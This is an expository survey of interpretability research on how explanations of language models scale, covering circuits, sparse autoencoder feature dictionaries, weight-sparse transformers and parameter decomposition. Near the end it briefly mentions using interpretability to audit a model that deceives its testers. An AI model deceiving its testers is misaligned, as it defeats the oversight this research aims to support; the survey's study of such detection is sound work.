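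Rai and colleagues tested overlap more directly by looking for one circuit for two tasks. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, they mixed addition with the box task and kept the top 5% of edges. This circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for separate circuits of the same size. Each separate circuit was almost useless on the other task, so the combined one evidently contained parts of both. It needed no extra edges for the second task, perhaps because 5% of the model's edges is about 80,000, far more than either task requires.

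The number of behaviours is even less certain than the overlap. In the quantization model, the number of skills grows roughly five- to eightfold for ten times the data. If the number of behaviours grew at the same rate and each circuit stayed the same size, the full list of circuits would grow by the same factor, before subtracting any overlap.

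## Feature dictionaries that keep finding more features

A circuit's edges show which parts of a model pass information to each other, but not what the information is about. To find that out, researchers study the model's internal state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a token. They train a dictionary of features, such as "San Francisco" or "error in computer code", and try to rewrite the list as a sum of a few of them. So far, the larger the dictionary they train, the more features they find in the same model.

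### More features than dimensions

The internal state of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, is a list of 3,584 numbers, or a point in 3,584-dimensional space. If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, the space would have room for only 3,584 features. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in many more by using directions that are nearly at right angles.

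A two-dimensional example shows the trade-off. Suppose five arrows point out from the centre of a circle, 72 degrees apart, and each represents one feature. When a single feature is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own arrow and 0.31 along the arrows on either side, so a network that ignores readings below 0.4 makes no mistakes. But if the two features on either side of a third are active together, the reading along the third arrow is 0.62 even though its feature is inactive. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

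Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, suits language because most features are irrelevant to most words. It is less suited to reversing or sorting a short list, because a network uses much the same features on every input. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested networks on these two tasks with fewer and fewer dimensions, and reports about 12 features for reversing and 10 for sorting. Once the networks had only one dimension per feature, removing more dimensions also removed features and eventually ruined performance.

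### How a dictionary rebuilds an internal state

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, compares the internal state x with every entry in the dictionary and gives each entry a strength:

f_i = max(0, e_i·x + b_i)

The second, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction d_i by its strength and adds up the results to give a rebuilt state:

x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Training adjusts all these numbers, including the constants b_i and c, to minimise

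‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

where every d_i has length 1. The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, so that only a few entries are active on each token. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k strongest entries.

Researchers choose the dictionary size, which is the total number of entries, before training starts, but they don't choose what the entries mean. After training, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate an entry most strongly and writes a label for it.

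Researchers usually report a dictionary's performance as the share of variance it explains. A dictionary that rebuilds every state perfectly scores 100%, and one that always gives the average state scores 0%.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the London boroughs

The first dictionaries were trained on very small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three dictionaries trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Each used fewer than 300 entries per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. Many entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

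| Entries | Dead | Alive | Entries for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. Setting this entry to ten times its maximum strength made Claude describe itself as the bridge. Another entry responded to many kinds of programming error but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

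Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, and tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. They also checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories, which were chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Concepts whose names appeared more often in text were much more likely to have their own entry. A concept had a 50% chance of having one if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive entries, which is roughly once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive entries.

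A concept without its own dictionary entry may still be present in the rebuilt state. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The missing boroughs are therefore good evidence that the list of labels is incomplete, but weaker evidence that the dictionary has lost the information.

### What substitution costs GPT-4

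Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations, keeping only the strongest entries on each token. Better initialization and an extra loss term reduced the share of dead entries to 7%, so the dictionary had more live entries than the Claude dictionary despite being half its size.

They tested the dictionary by replacing GPT-4's internal state at one layer with the rebuilt state and running the later layers on it. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from substitution with the damage from setting the whole internal state to zero. Setting the state to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

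Replacing the entries with labels loses still more information. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues replaced each entry's actual strength with the strength predicted by a simple text pattern, such as a particular phrase with one word left open. Even with the best dictionary, this lost most of what the dictionary had captured, though the model still predicted text better than a table of word pairs would. Richer descriptions in English would presumably do better. A faithful explanation has to include some rule for when each entry is active, and the figures for rebuilt states assume that the encoder supplies it.

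### Reconstruction since then

Later work has covered more models and more layers. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion weights. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used versions of these dictionaries with 16,000 and 262,000 entries, far fewer than the dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4 have.

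Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, November 2026) measured how well a dictionary reconstructed internal states from the middle of Llama-3.1 8B, with an average of 32 active entries per token. They also varied how many different states the dictionary was trained on, while keeping the total amount of training fixed.

| Entries | Variance explained | Different internal states needed |
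|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | 20–40 million |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 40–80 million |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 80–160 million |
| 128,000 | 72.0% | 160–320 million |

Each doubling of the dictionary increases the explained share by two or three percentage points and requires about twice as many different states. Repeating the same states can't replace new ones, because the dictionary can't include a feature that never occurs in the sample. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens has only a 27% chance of appearing in a sample of 320 million.

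The curve fitted to these results levels off at 76%, however large the dictionary. Allowing more active entries per token raises the percentage explained faster than enlarging the dictionary does. After the same amount of training, a dictionary of 32,000 entries with about 100 active per token explained 76.3%, compared with 71.1% for one of 128,000 entries with 32 active. The two used different encoders, so the comparison isn't exact.

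Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4 has a similar limit. With n entries and 32 active per token, their formula gives

share of variance unexplained ≈ 1.49 · n^(−0.163) + 0.20

Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many dictionary entries, and adding entries does not reduce the second term. With 128 active entries, halving the first term takes about 23 times as many dictionary entries, and the second term falls only to 0.18.

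### The unexplained remainder

Some of the unexplained remainder affects the model's performance, so an explanation can't leave it all out as random noise. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, cite earlier research in which replacing a model's states with rebuilt ones raised its loss several times as much as random changes of the same size did. Gao and colleagues suggest that their fixed term could be part noise and part structure that a dictionary can't express.

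Zaher and colleagues looked for such structure in 844 dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models. A dictionary adds together a few straight directions, so it can only approximate internal states that lie on a curved surface. To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, they also trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces. The dictionaries rebuilt flat surfaces almost perfectly. For most of the 150 surfaces, the number of dimensions largely determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and the curvature largely determined how much error remained at the largest size, 4,096 entries.

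In the Gemma models, larger dictionaries helped less at layers where the internal states were more curved. Curvature also predicted the results for held-out blocks of layers better than layer position did. Zaher and colleagues don't know whether the remaining error would vanish with an unlimited dictionary. If curvature causes most of that error, a notation that allowed curves could explain more with fewer entries.

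### Splitting and absorption

The 11 entries for San Francisco in the largest Claude dictionary are an example of feature splitting, in which several narrower entries replace a broad one as a dictionary grows. In the same comparison, the two larger dictionaries had a group of entries about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest one. Splitting a known topic and revealing a new one both increase the number of entries.

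Splitting can also leave gaps in the broader entries. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for words that begin with S and later gains one for "snake". The broad entry may stop responding to "snake", because the narrow one now covers it and training favors fewer active entries. Researchers call this feature absorption. It makes the explanation longer and less accurate, because the label "begins with S" now has an unstated exception.

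When Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 entries on more varied states, reconstruction improved but absorption increased. One remedy for absorption is Matryoshka training, named after nested Russian dolls. McDougall and colleagues used it for Gemma Scope 2. The first part of the dictionary must rebuild the internal state on its own, and so must each larger part that contains it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* notes that this encourages the smaller parts to keep broad, reusable entries.

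### Curved families of features

The simplest account of dictionary growth is that every new entry reveals a new feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, apply the quantization model to dictionaries, with features in place of skills. They assume that each feature is either present or absent and needs one entry, and that the ith most common feature has frequency p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)). The best dictionary of N entries then covers the N most common features, and the loss from the others falls as N^(−α). With α = 0.5, ten times as many entries reduce this loss to about a third. This account fits the Claude results, in which common concepts got entries first.

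But some features come in continuous families. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1 8B represents the days of the week around a loop, and ages, temperatures and colours on other curved shapes. Moving the model's internal state gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changed its output smoothly.

A dictionary can rebuild every point on a circle with four entries, which point up, down, left and right. It includes opposite directions because strengths can't be negative. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, a dictionary could slightly lower its training loss by using 24 entries instead, each covering a short arc, even though the extra entries added no information about the circle.

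To see how much of a dictionary such families could use up, they suppose that the loss from a family with n entries falls as n^(−β). The best dictionary minimises Σ p_i n_i^(−β) for a fixed total number of entries. At the optimum, one more entry must help every family equally, so p_i n_i^(−β−1) is the same for all of them, and

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is larger than α, the number of families the dictionary covers grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, the most common families take a fixed share of all new entries, and the number covered grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many entries cover five times as many families. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, that feature took about 97 million of the 100 million entries, and the dictionary found just 3 million features.

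Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. In their tests, β was about 0.05 for points on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, and a dictionary could use at least 10,000 entries on one such sphere. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, adding entries for a family stopped helping after about two per dimension. They consider the varying distances more realistic, since features occur at different strengths, and call this result probably the strongest argument against their worry.

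Their estimates of α are rough. They suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often the entries in some Gemma Scope dictionaries were active. This seems doubtful, because those frequencies fell with rank to the power of −0.57 to −0.74. In their formula that power is −(1+α), so α would be negative. The loss curves of language models suggest an α of 0.07 to 0.34. That range is still above 0.05, so the outcome depends mostly on whether real families resemble hollow spheres.

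In real dictionaries, Bhalla and colleagues found some parts of a curve split more finely than necessary and other parts covered by several redundant entries. They could partly undo this by grouping entries that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. An explanation could then describe each group as a single curve, which might be much shorter than listing the entries.

### Does the count level off?

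*Superposition as Lossy Compression* compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The December 2025 paper tested dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 entries on a toy network with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three small tasks of four bits each. When the sparsity penalty λ was 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 the number kept rising through every size tested, which the paper attributes to splitting. At 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

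The test counts effective features rather than entries. If entry i accounts for a share p_i of all activity, the effective number is

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

A thousand equally active entries have an effective number of 1,000. If a million rare entries are added and together account for 1% of the activity, the effective number rises to only about 1,130. This count can therefore level off while a dictionary keeps finding rare features, so the test doesn't contradict the results for Claude. The toy network also had few features to find, whereas nobody knows of such a limit for language.

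The test shows that a feature count can't be interpreted without knowing the settings that produced it. The paper recommends comparing networks only under identical settings.

### Choosing a size by description length

Reconstruction accuracy alone can't determine the right size for a dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could have an entry for every possible internal state. A single active entry would then reconstruct each state perfectly, but the dictionary would be a lookup table.

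*Interpretability as Compression* proposes choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest message from which a receiver can rebuild a model's internal states to within a tolerance. The message contains the decoder, sent once, and the active entries and their strengths for every token. A larger dictionary makes the decoder and each entry's name longer, but it can reach the same tolerance with fewer active entries.

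The table applies this idea to Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, with a tolerance of 40% of the variance. It assumes that each entry's direction has 10,000 numbers, and that each number and each strength takes 8 bits. The last row goes slightly beyond the range of the fit. Message lengths are in billions of bits.

| Entries | Active per token | Bits per token | Decoder | Message for 1 million tokens | For 100 million | For 1 billion |
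|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 224 | 3,500 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 351 | 3,500 |
| 131,000 | 42 | 880 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 99 | 890 |
| 1 million | 17 or 18 | 440 | 84 | 84 | 128 | 524 |

The smallest dictionary is best for a million tokens, the middle one for 100 million, and the largest for a billion. This criterion prevents unlimited growth, but the size it selects depends on the amount of text as well as on the model, as with epiplexity. A stricter tolerance also favours larger dictionaries, because a small dictionary needs very many active entries to meet it.

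### Hundreds of millions of features

If a model with 70 billion weights has stored 6 billion bits of separate facts, and each feature accounts for 12 bits, then as a rough estimate, a complete dictionary would have 500 million features. That is about 40 times the number of alive entries in the largest Claude dictionary.

Every number in this estimate is uncertain. Six billion bits is less than a tenth of a bit per weight. If the model stored the 2 bits per weight measured with invented biographies, it would hold 140 billion bits, or nearly 12 billion features. The 12 bits per feature is a guess, and a feature involved in many facts would account for more, so fewer features would be enough. The calculation also assumes that each piece of information has its own direction and that all of them appear at the layer under study. A model could instead store a fact in its weights and represent it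 in its internal state only as a combination of broader features.

The frequency rule for Claude gives a similar order of magnitude. Suppose a model learns a fact well only if it appears about 1,000 times in training. With a trillion training tokens, the rarest such fact appears once per billion tokens, and finding its entry would take a dictionary with about a billion alive entries. With ten trillion tokens, the model would learn facts ten times rarer, and the dictionary would have to be ten times as large. Even the billion-entry estimate extends the rule about eighty times beyond the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues tested.

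Such a dictionary would be far longer than the model. With internal states of about 8,000 numbers, the decoder for 500 million features would need 4 terabytes at 8 bits a number, while the model's weights need 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Among existing dictionaries, the largest that Zaher and colleagues studied for Gemma 2 9B have about a million entries. Including both encoder and decoder, one of them contains 7.5 billion numbers, nearly as many as the model has weights, and describes only one of the model's 42 layers. These dictionaries may make a model easier to read, but they don't shorten its description.

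The compute needed to find features could grow faster than the number of features. Templeton and colleagues reason that if each feature must appear a fixed number of times in training, the data needed is proportional to the number of features. Compute is proportional to the number of features times the amount of data, so finding 40 times as many features would take about 1,600 times the compute. Gao and colleagues measured somewhat slower growth in the data needed to train feature dictionaries on GPT-4, but they expect that trend to break at larger dictionary sizes.

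### Growth in the model or in the dictionary

Most of the growth described so far happened while the model stayed the same. For example, the dictionaries with one million and 34 million entries both describe the same trained version of Claude 3 Sonnet. The larger dictionary shows that earlier ones were incomplete, but not that the model's shortest explanation had become longer.

Some of the new entries clearly correspond to something in the model, since Claude contains information about earthquakes and the boroughs of London regardless of the dictionary. It is hard to say how many of them do. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Claude's training data, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which of the two determined the frequency threshold. If it was the dictionaries' text, training a dictionary on more passages about London would produce more borough entries without any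 change in Claude.

Using many entries to cover a single curved family of features is wasteful, but it seems to explain only part of the growth. If thousands of entries covered one simple curve, many would point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such near-duplicates in Gemma Scope dictionaries and found few. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 entries extremely close to another entry, and in the one dictionary they examined further, that other entry was always dead. An image-recognition network had many more near-duplicates, though some may have been plain copies. The check would miss less extreme splitting, such as 11 entries for one city.

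To learn whether the model's complexity grows, researchers need to keep the dictionary's settings fixed and change the model. Gao and colleagues did this with a series of models that shared GPT-4's design. For the same number of active entries, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Similarly, with 32,000 entries, Koriagin and colleagues explained 79.6% of the variance in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, but 74.3% in one with 8 billion. Some of the difference may arise because larger models usually have longer internal states, so there are more numbers to reconstruct.

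The evidence on breadth is mixed. Koriagin and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 32,000 entries on Llama's internal states, each for a single kind of text. If narrower text involved fewer features, these dictionaries should have explained more of the variance than the one for general web text, which explained 68.0%. The dictionary for Python code explained 71.6%, but the one for mathematical text explained only 66.7%. This comparison varies what the model reads rather than what it learned, so it is at best an indirect test.

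None of these experiments isolates the effect of training data. The saved copies of each Pythia model would allow a more direct test, because they are the same size but come from different points in training. Researchers could train a dictionary on each copy with the same settings and compare how many entries each dictionary needs to reach a given loss after substitution. They would also have to check that new entries represent new features, for example by grouping entries that lie on the same curve.

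## Networks built or rewritten to be easier to explain

A developer could limit the length of a network's explanation by training the network to have few connections. For networks already trained, researchers have tried rewriting the weights as a list of simpler parts, only a few of which matter for any one input.

### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from nearly every entry of the internal state. Many of these connections may do nothing useful. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability publication, describes interference weights, which connect two features only because all the features share a limited number of dimensions. Such a weight can be large even if the two features never interact on real text, so its size can mislead anyone trying to interpret the network.

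In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while limiting the number of nonzero weights. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They initially allowed all the weights to be nonzero, then lowered the limit to its final value over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

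They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, a program searched for the smallest group of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15 with every other node frozen at its average value. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node is a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head or internal state.

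On average, the resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense network that predicted code equally well. Each edge is one nonzero weight, a much finer unit than the edges counted in GPT-2 and Pythia, which connect whole attention heads. When the researchers removed only the circuit from the network, performance on the task collapsed.

### A circuit with nine edges

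The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

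This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. An account of what these components do on all text would also have to cover the other 32.

Another circuit controls whether the network closes one list or two nested ones. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far, so the average is higher inside a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets. The complete network did make this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a small edge count, because the researchers used it to predict errors on inputs that they had not used to find the circuit.

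The researchers picked circuits that looked simple, and each still took one person roughly a day to explain. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out other components with 1,217 more edges.

### How many bits a sparse network takes

A complete description of a sparse network lists the position and value of each nonzero weight. If L0 of the network's N weights are nonzero, listing their positions takes L0 log₂ N bits, or log₂ N bits each. Because the order of the list doesn't matter, a more efficient code can store the positions in about L0 log₂(2.72 N/L0) bits.

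Suppose a network has a billion weights and a million of them are nonzero. Listing the positions of the nonzero weights one by one takes 30 bits each, or 30 million bits, while the better code takes 11.4 million. Their values take another 16 million bits at 16 bits each. With the better code, the total is about 27 million bits, compared with 16 billion for a dense network of the same size. The table shows what happens when either the total number of weights or the number of nonzero weights grows tenfold.

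| Total weights | Nonzero weights | Positions (million bits) | Values (million bits) | Total (million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 million | 11.4 | 16 | 27.4 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 14.7 | 16 | 30.7 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 80.8 | 160 | 240.8 |

Making the network ten times larger lengthens the description by only 12%, but allowing ten times as many nonzero weights makes it almost nine times as long. The formula doesn't include the amount of training data, so once a developer has fixed the network's size and the number of nonzero weights, more data can change which weights are nonzero but can't lengthen the description. The drawback is that the first network in the table can't hold more than 27.4 million bits of knowledge, whatever its training data contain.

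The experiments show the same tradeoff. With the network's total size fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues report that training on more tokens improved the networks' predictions but generally made the pruned circuits for single tasks larger. They mention this only as a general tendency, but it bears directly on whether explanations grow with data because the tasks and the target loss stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues, however, saw no steady growth in circuit size during training in the Pythia models.

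### Circuits that misdescribe the network

A small circuit is less impressive if pruning can find one for almost any task. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse transformers on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits were smaller than a dense network's. He then pruned these transformers on a nonsensical task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version, which used "he" and "she".

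In another test, sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him". Drori pruned the network using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The original network was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. But pruning often produced a circuit that relied on the second method and failed on same-gender sentences. Different random starting points led to different circuits.

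Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. His circuits may also be less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues, because he set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages. He chose zero to make the circuits smaller, and says in hindsight that averages might have been more faithful. Using averages would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching "he" and "she". Nobody has yet shown that the 16-fold advantage holds under a stricter test of faithfulness.

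### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a short description of when each weight matters across all the text a network handles, without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 small Python functions, each picking out the positions where the weight should matter.

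To test a function, they restored the weight only at the positions it picked out and measured what share of the lost performance came back. They called this share the recovery. They then restored the weight everywhere else instead and called the share that came back the inverse. The function's score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A function with a recovery of 0.9 and an inverse of 0.2 scores 0.8. To pass, a function has to score at least 0.75 and pick out no more than half of all positions, which rules out functions that pick out every position. For one weight in the network from Gao and colleagues, a function that picks out the words `import` and `from` had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

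The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new samples of text was reliably high.

| Network | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
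| Dense, Pythia with 70 million weights | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense networks is large, and it widens as the test gets stricter. But even in the best network, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Some of these weights have almost no measurable effect. Others may depend on something the functions can't express, since the functions only check nearby tokens. One weight involved in closing strings scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight.

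A description of when a weight matters doesn't specify what the weight does at those positions, so nobody could recompute the network's output from a full set of such descriptions. The set would also be long. The median function for the Python network is 186 characters, or about 1,500 bits, while the weight's position and value in the example above take about 27 bits. If every nonzero weight needed a 186-character description, the set would grow as follows. Reading times use the day-and-night pace that Suzuki and Wang assume.

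| Nonzero weights | Functions to write and test | Length of catalogue | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 million | 186 million characters | 4 months |
| 10 million | 1 billion | 1.9 billion characters | 3 years |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 186 billion characters | 330 years |

The computation needed to test the functions in the catalogue grows faster than the catalogue itself. Each test runs the network over a body of text twice, and each run takes more computation in a larger network. If the number of functions and the computation per run are both proportional to the number of nonzero weights, a network with ten times as many nonzero weights takes about a hundred times the computation to test.

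Grouping weights could shorten the catalogue. One neuron in the Python network responds to numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe each of its nine nonzero input weights separately, some as responding to one-digit numbers and others to two- or three-digit numbers. The description "detects numbers" is much shorter, but it leaves out these differences.

### Bridges to dense models

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense ones of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but think sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones. *The difference between activation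 sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post from the same project, says that having to train a new model is a downside, but that the researchers accept it because the circuits are so clean.

They have therefore tried to use a sparse network to explain a dense one. They train the sparse network alongside pairs of maps, called bridges, that convert the dense network's internal state into the sparse network's and back. There is a bridge before every attention and MLP block. The training goal is for a run to start in one network, cross a bridge and finish in the other with little change in the output.

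In a test with four-layer networks, the researchers gave the sparse and dense networks a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed one channel in the sparse network to the value it would have had for a single quotation mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a similar test on whether a line of code should end with a colon.

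This suggests that the channel corresponds to something the dense network uses, but not that the dense network closes strings with the same nine edges. A full explanation of the dense network would also have to include the bridges and whatever they fail to convert. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They consider it too expensive to explain a frontier model on all its training text, so they suggest training a bridged sparse network on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

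Other researchers look for sparse structure in dense networks without training a sparse one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, aim to avoid the extra computation of sparse training by decomposing the weights of an existing transformer. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders. If that holds, dense networks may need less rewriting than is often assumed, at least for tracing circuits.

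### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition rewrites a network's weights as a sum of components, with the aim of using as few of them as possible on each input. In the first version, which Braun and colleagues published in 2025, each component had as many numbers as the whole network, so a thousand components would take a thousand times the network's memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call that version impractical because it needs too much computation and is sensitive to its settings.

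The later versions split each weight matrix W into much simpler pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Piece c measures how far the input points in the direction v_c and adds that amount of u_c to the output. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has about 590,000 numbers, but each piece has only 1,536. A second network, the selector, estimates which pieces matter for each token.

Training penalises the number of pieces in use and adds a further penalty for those used often. In the 2026 method from Bushnaq and colleagues, the further penalty for a piece needed on n tokens is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). A piece needed on 1,000 tokens adds 9,967 units, while two pieces needed on 500 tokens each add 8,969 together, so training tends to separate unrelated functions that share a piece. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that errors in a frequently used piece add up over more tokens, so the piece has to be stated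 more precisely, which lengthens the description.

They split the 24 matrices in the four layers of their 67-million-weight language model into 9,972 pieces. The model used 205 of these on an average token, and identifying them takes about 1,440 bits. When they kept only those pieces, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, roughly the loss the original model achieved with 12% of its training compute. The GPT-4 dictionary did about as badly, at 10% of training compute, although it replaced only one layer. The comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size.

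The decomposition shortens the explanation of each token much more than the explanation of the whole model. The 205 pieces contain 1–3% as many numbers as the original matrices. All 9,972 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. Going by its published dimensions, the selector has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* would count the selector towards the length of the explanation, unless someone found a shorter rule for when each piece matters.

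Training the decomposition's selector alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model, by the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token. This is far less than the 100-fold or greater increase in computation from weight sparsity, but the estimate comes from a single small model, and the ratio could change with size.

The researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the forum post announcing the work. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) consider it hard to scale. They applied it to one matrix of Gemma 2 2B, then showed a language model five passages, four of which activated the same piece, and asked it to pick out the odd one. The language model was right 20% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 62% when they used their own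 method.

Cao and colleagues train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, rather than the whole network's final output, and tie each piece to a feature in the internal state. The largest model they applied this to was Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, but they decomposed only one of its matrices. They also dropped the requirement that unused pieces can be removed in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Bushnaq and colleagues rely on that requirement to merge explanations of separate inputs into one account, so the newer pieces may be easier to read but harder to combine. As of late 2026, the largest language model decomposed across all its layers with these methods still appears to be the one with 67 million weights.

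## Whether interpretability can stay tractable as frontier models grow

Frontier models, the most capable ones, probably have more than ten thousand times as many weights as the 67-million-weight model that researchers have decomposed across all its layers. How much this gap matters depends on what the explanation is for. A complete account covers everything a model does, but an auditor may need an account of only one dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving its testers. Someone deciding whether to release a model may want only a useful prediction, such as how often it will fail on unfamiliar inputs, even if no one can understand how the prediction was produced.

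### A ten-terabyte manual

One pessimistic argument is that a complete explanation can't be much shorter than the network, because training fills the weights with information and the explanation has to include all of it. A ten-terabyte model would then need an explanation of about ten terabytes, as long as eight million copies of *Moby-Dick*. At the day-and-night reading pace that Suzuki and Wang assume, one person would need 20,000 years to read it. Relying on concepts that readers already know might make the explanation a hundred times shorter, but reading it would still take 200 years.

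The size of the network is only an upper limit on the length of a complete explanation. If each 16-bit weight holds the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured, the model contains about 2.3 terabytes of information, and short rules may replace some of that. The theorems on minimum length don't rule out a much shorter explanation. But 2.3 terabytes would take 4,500 years to read, so a complete explanation would have to be far shorter for a person to finish it.

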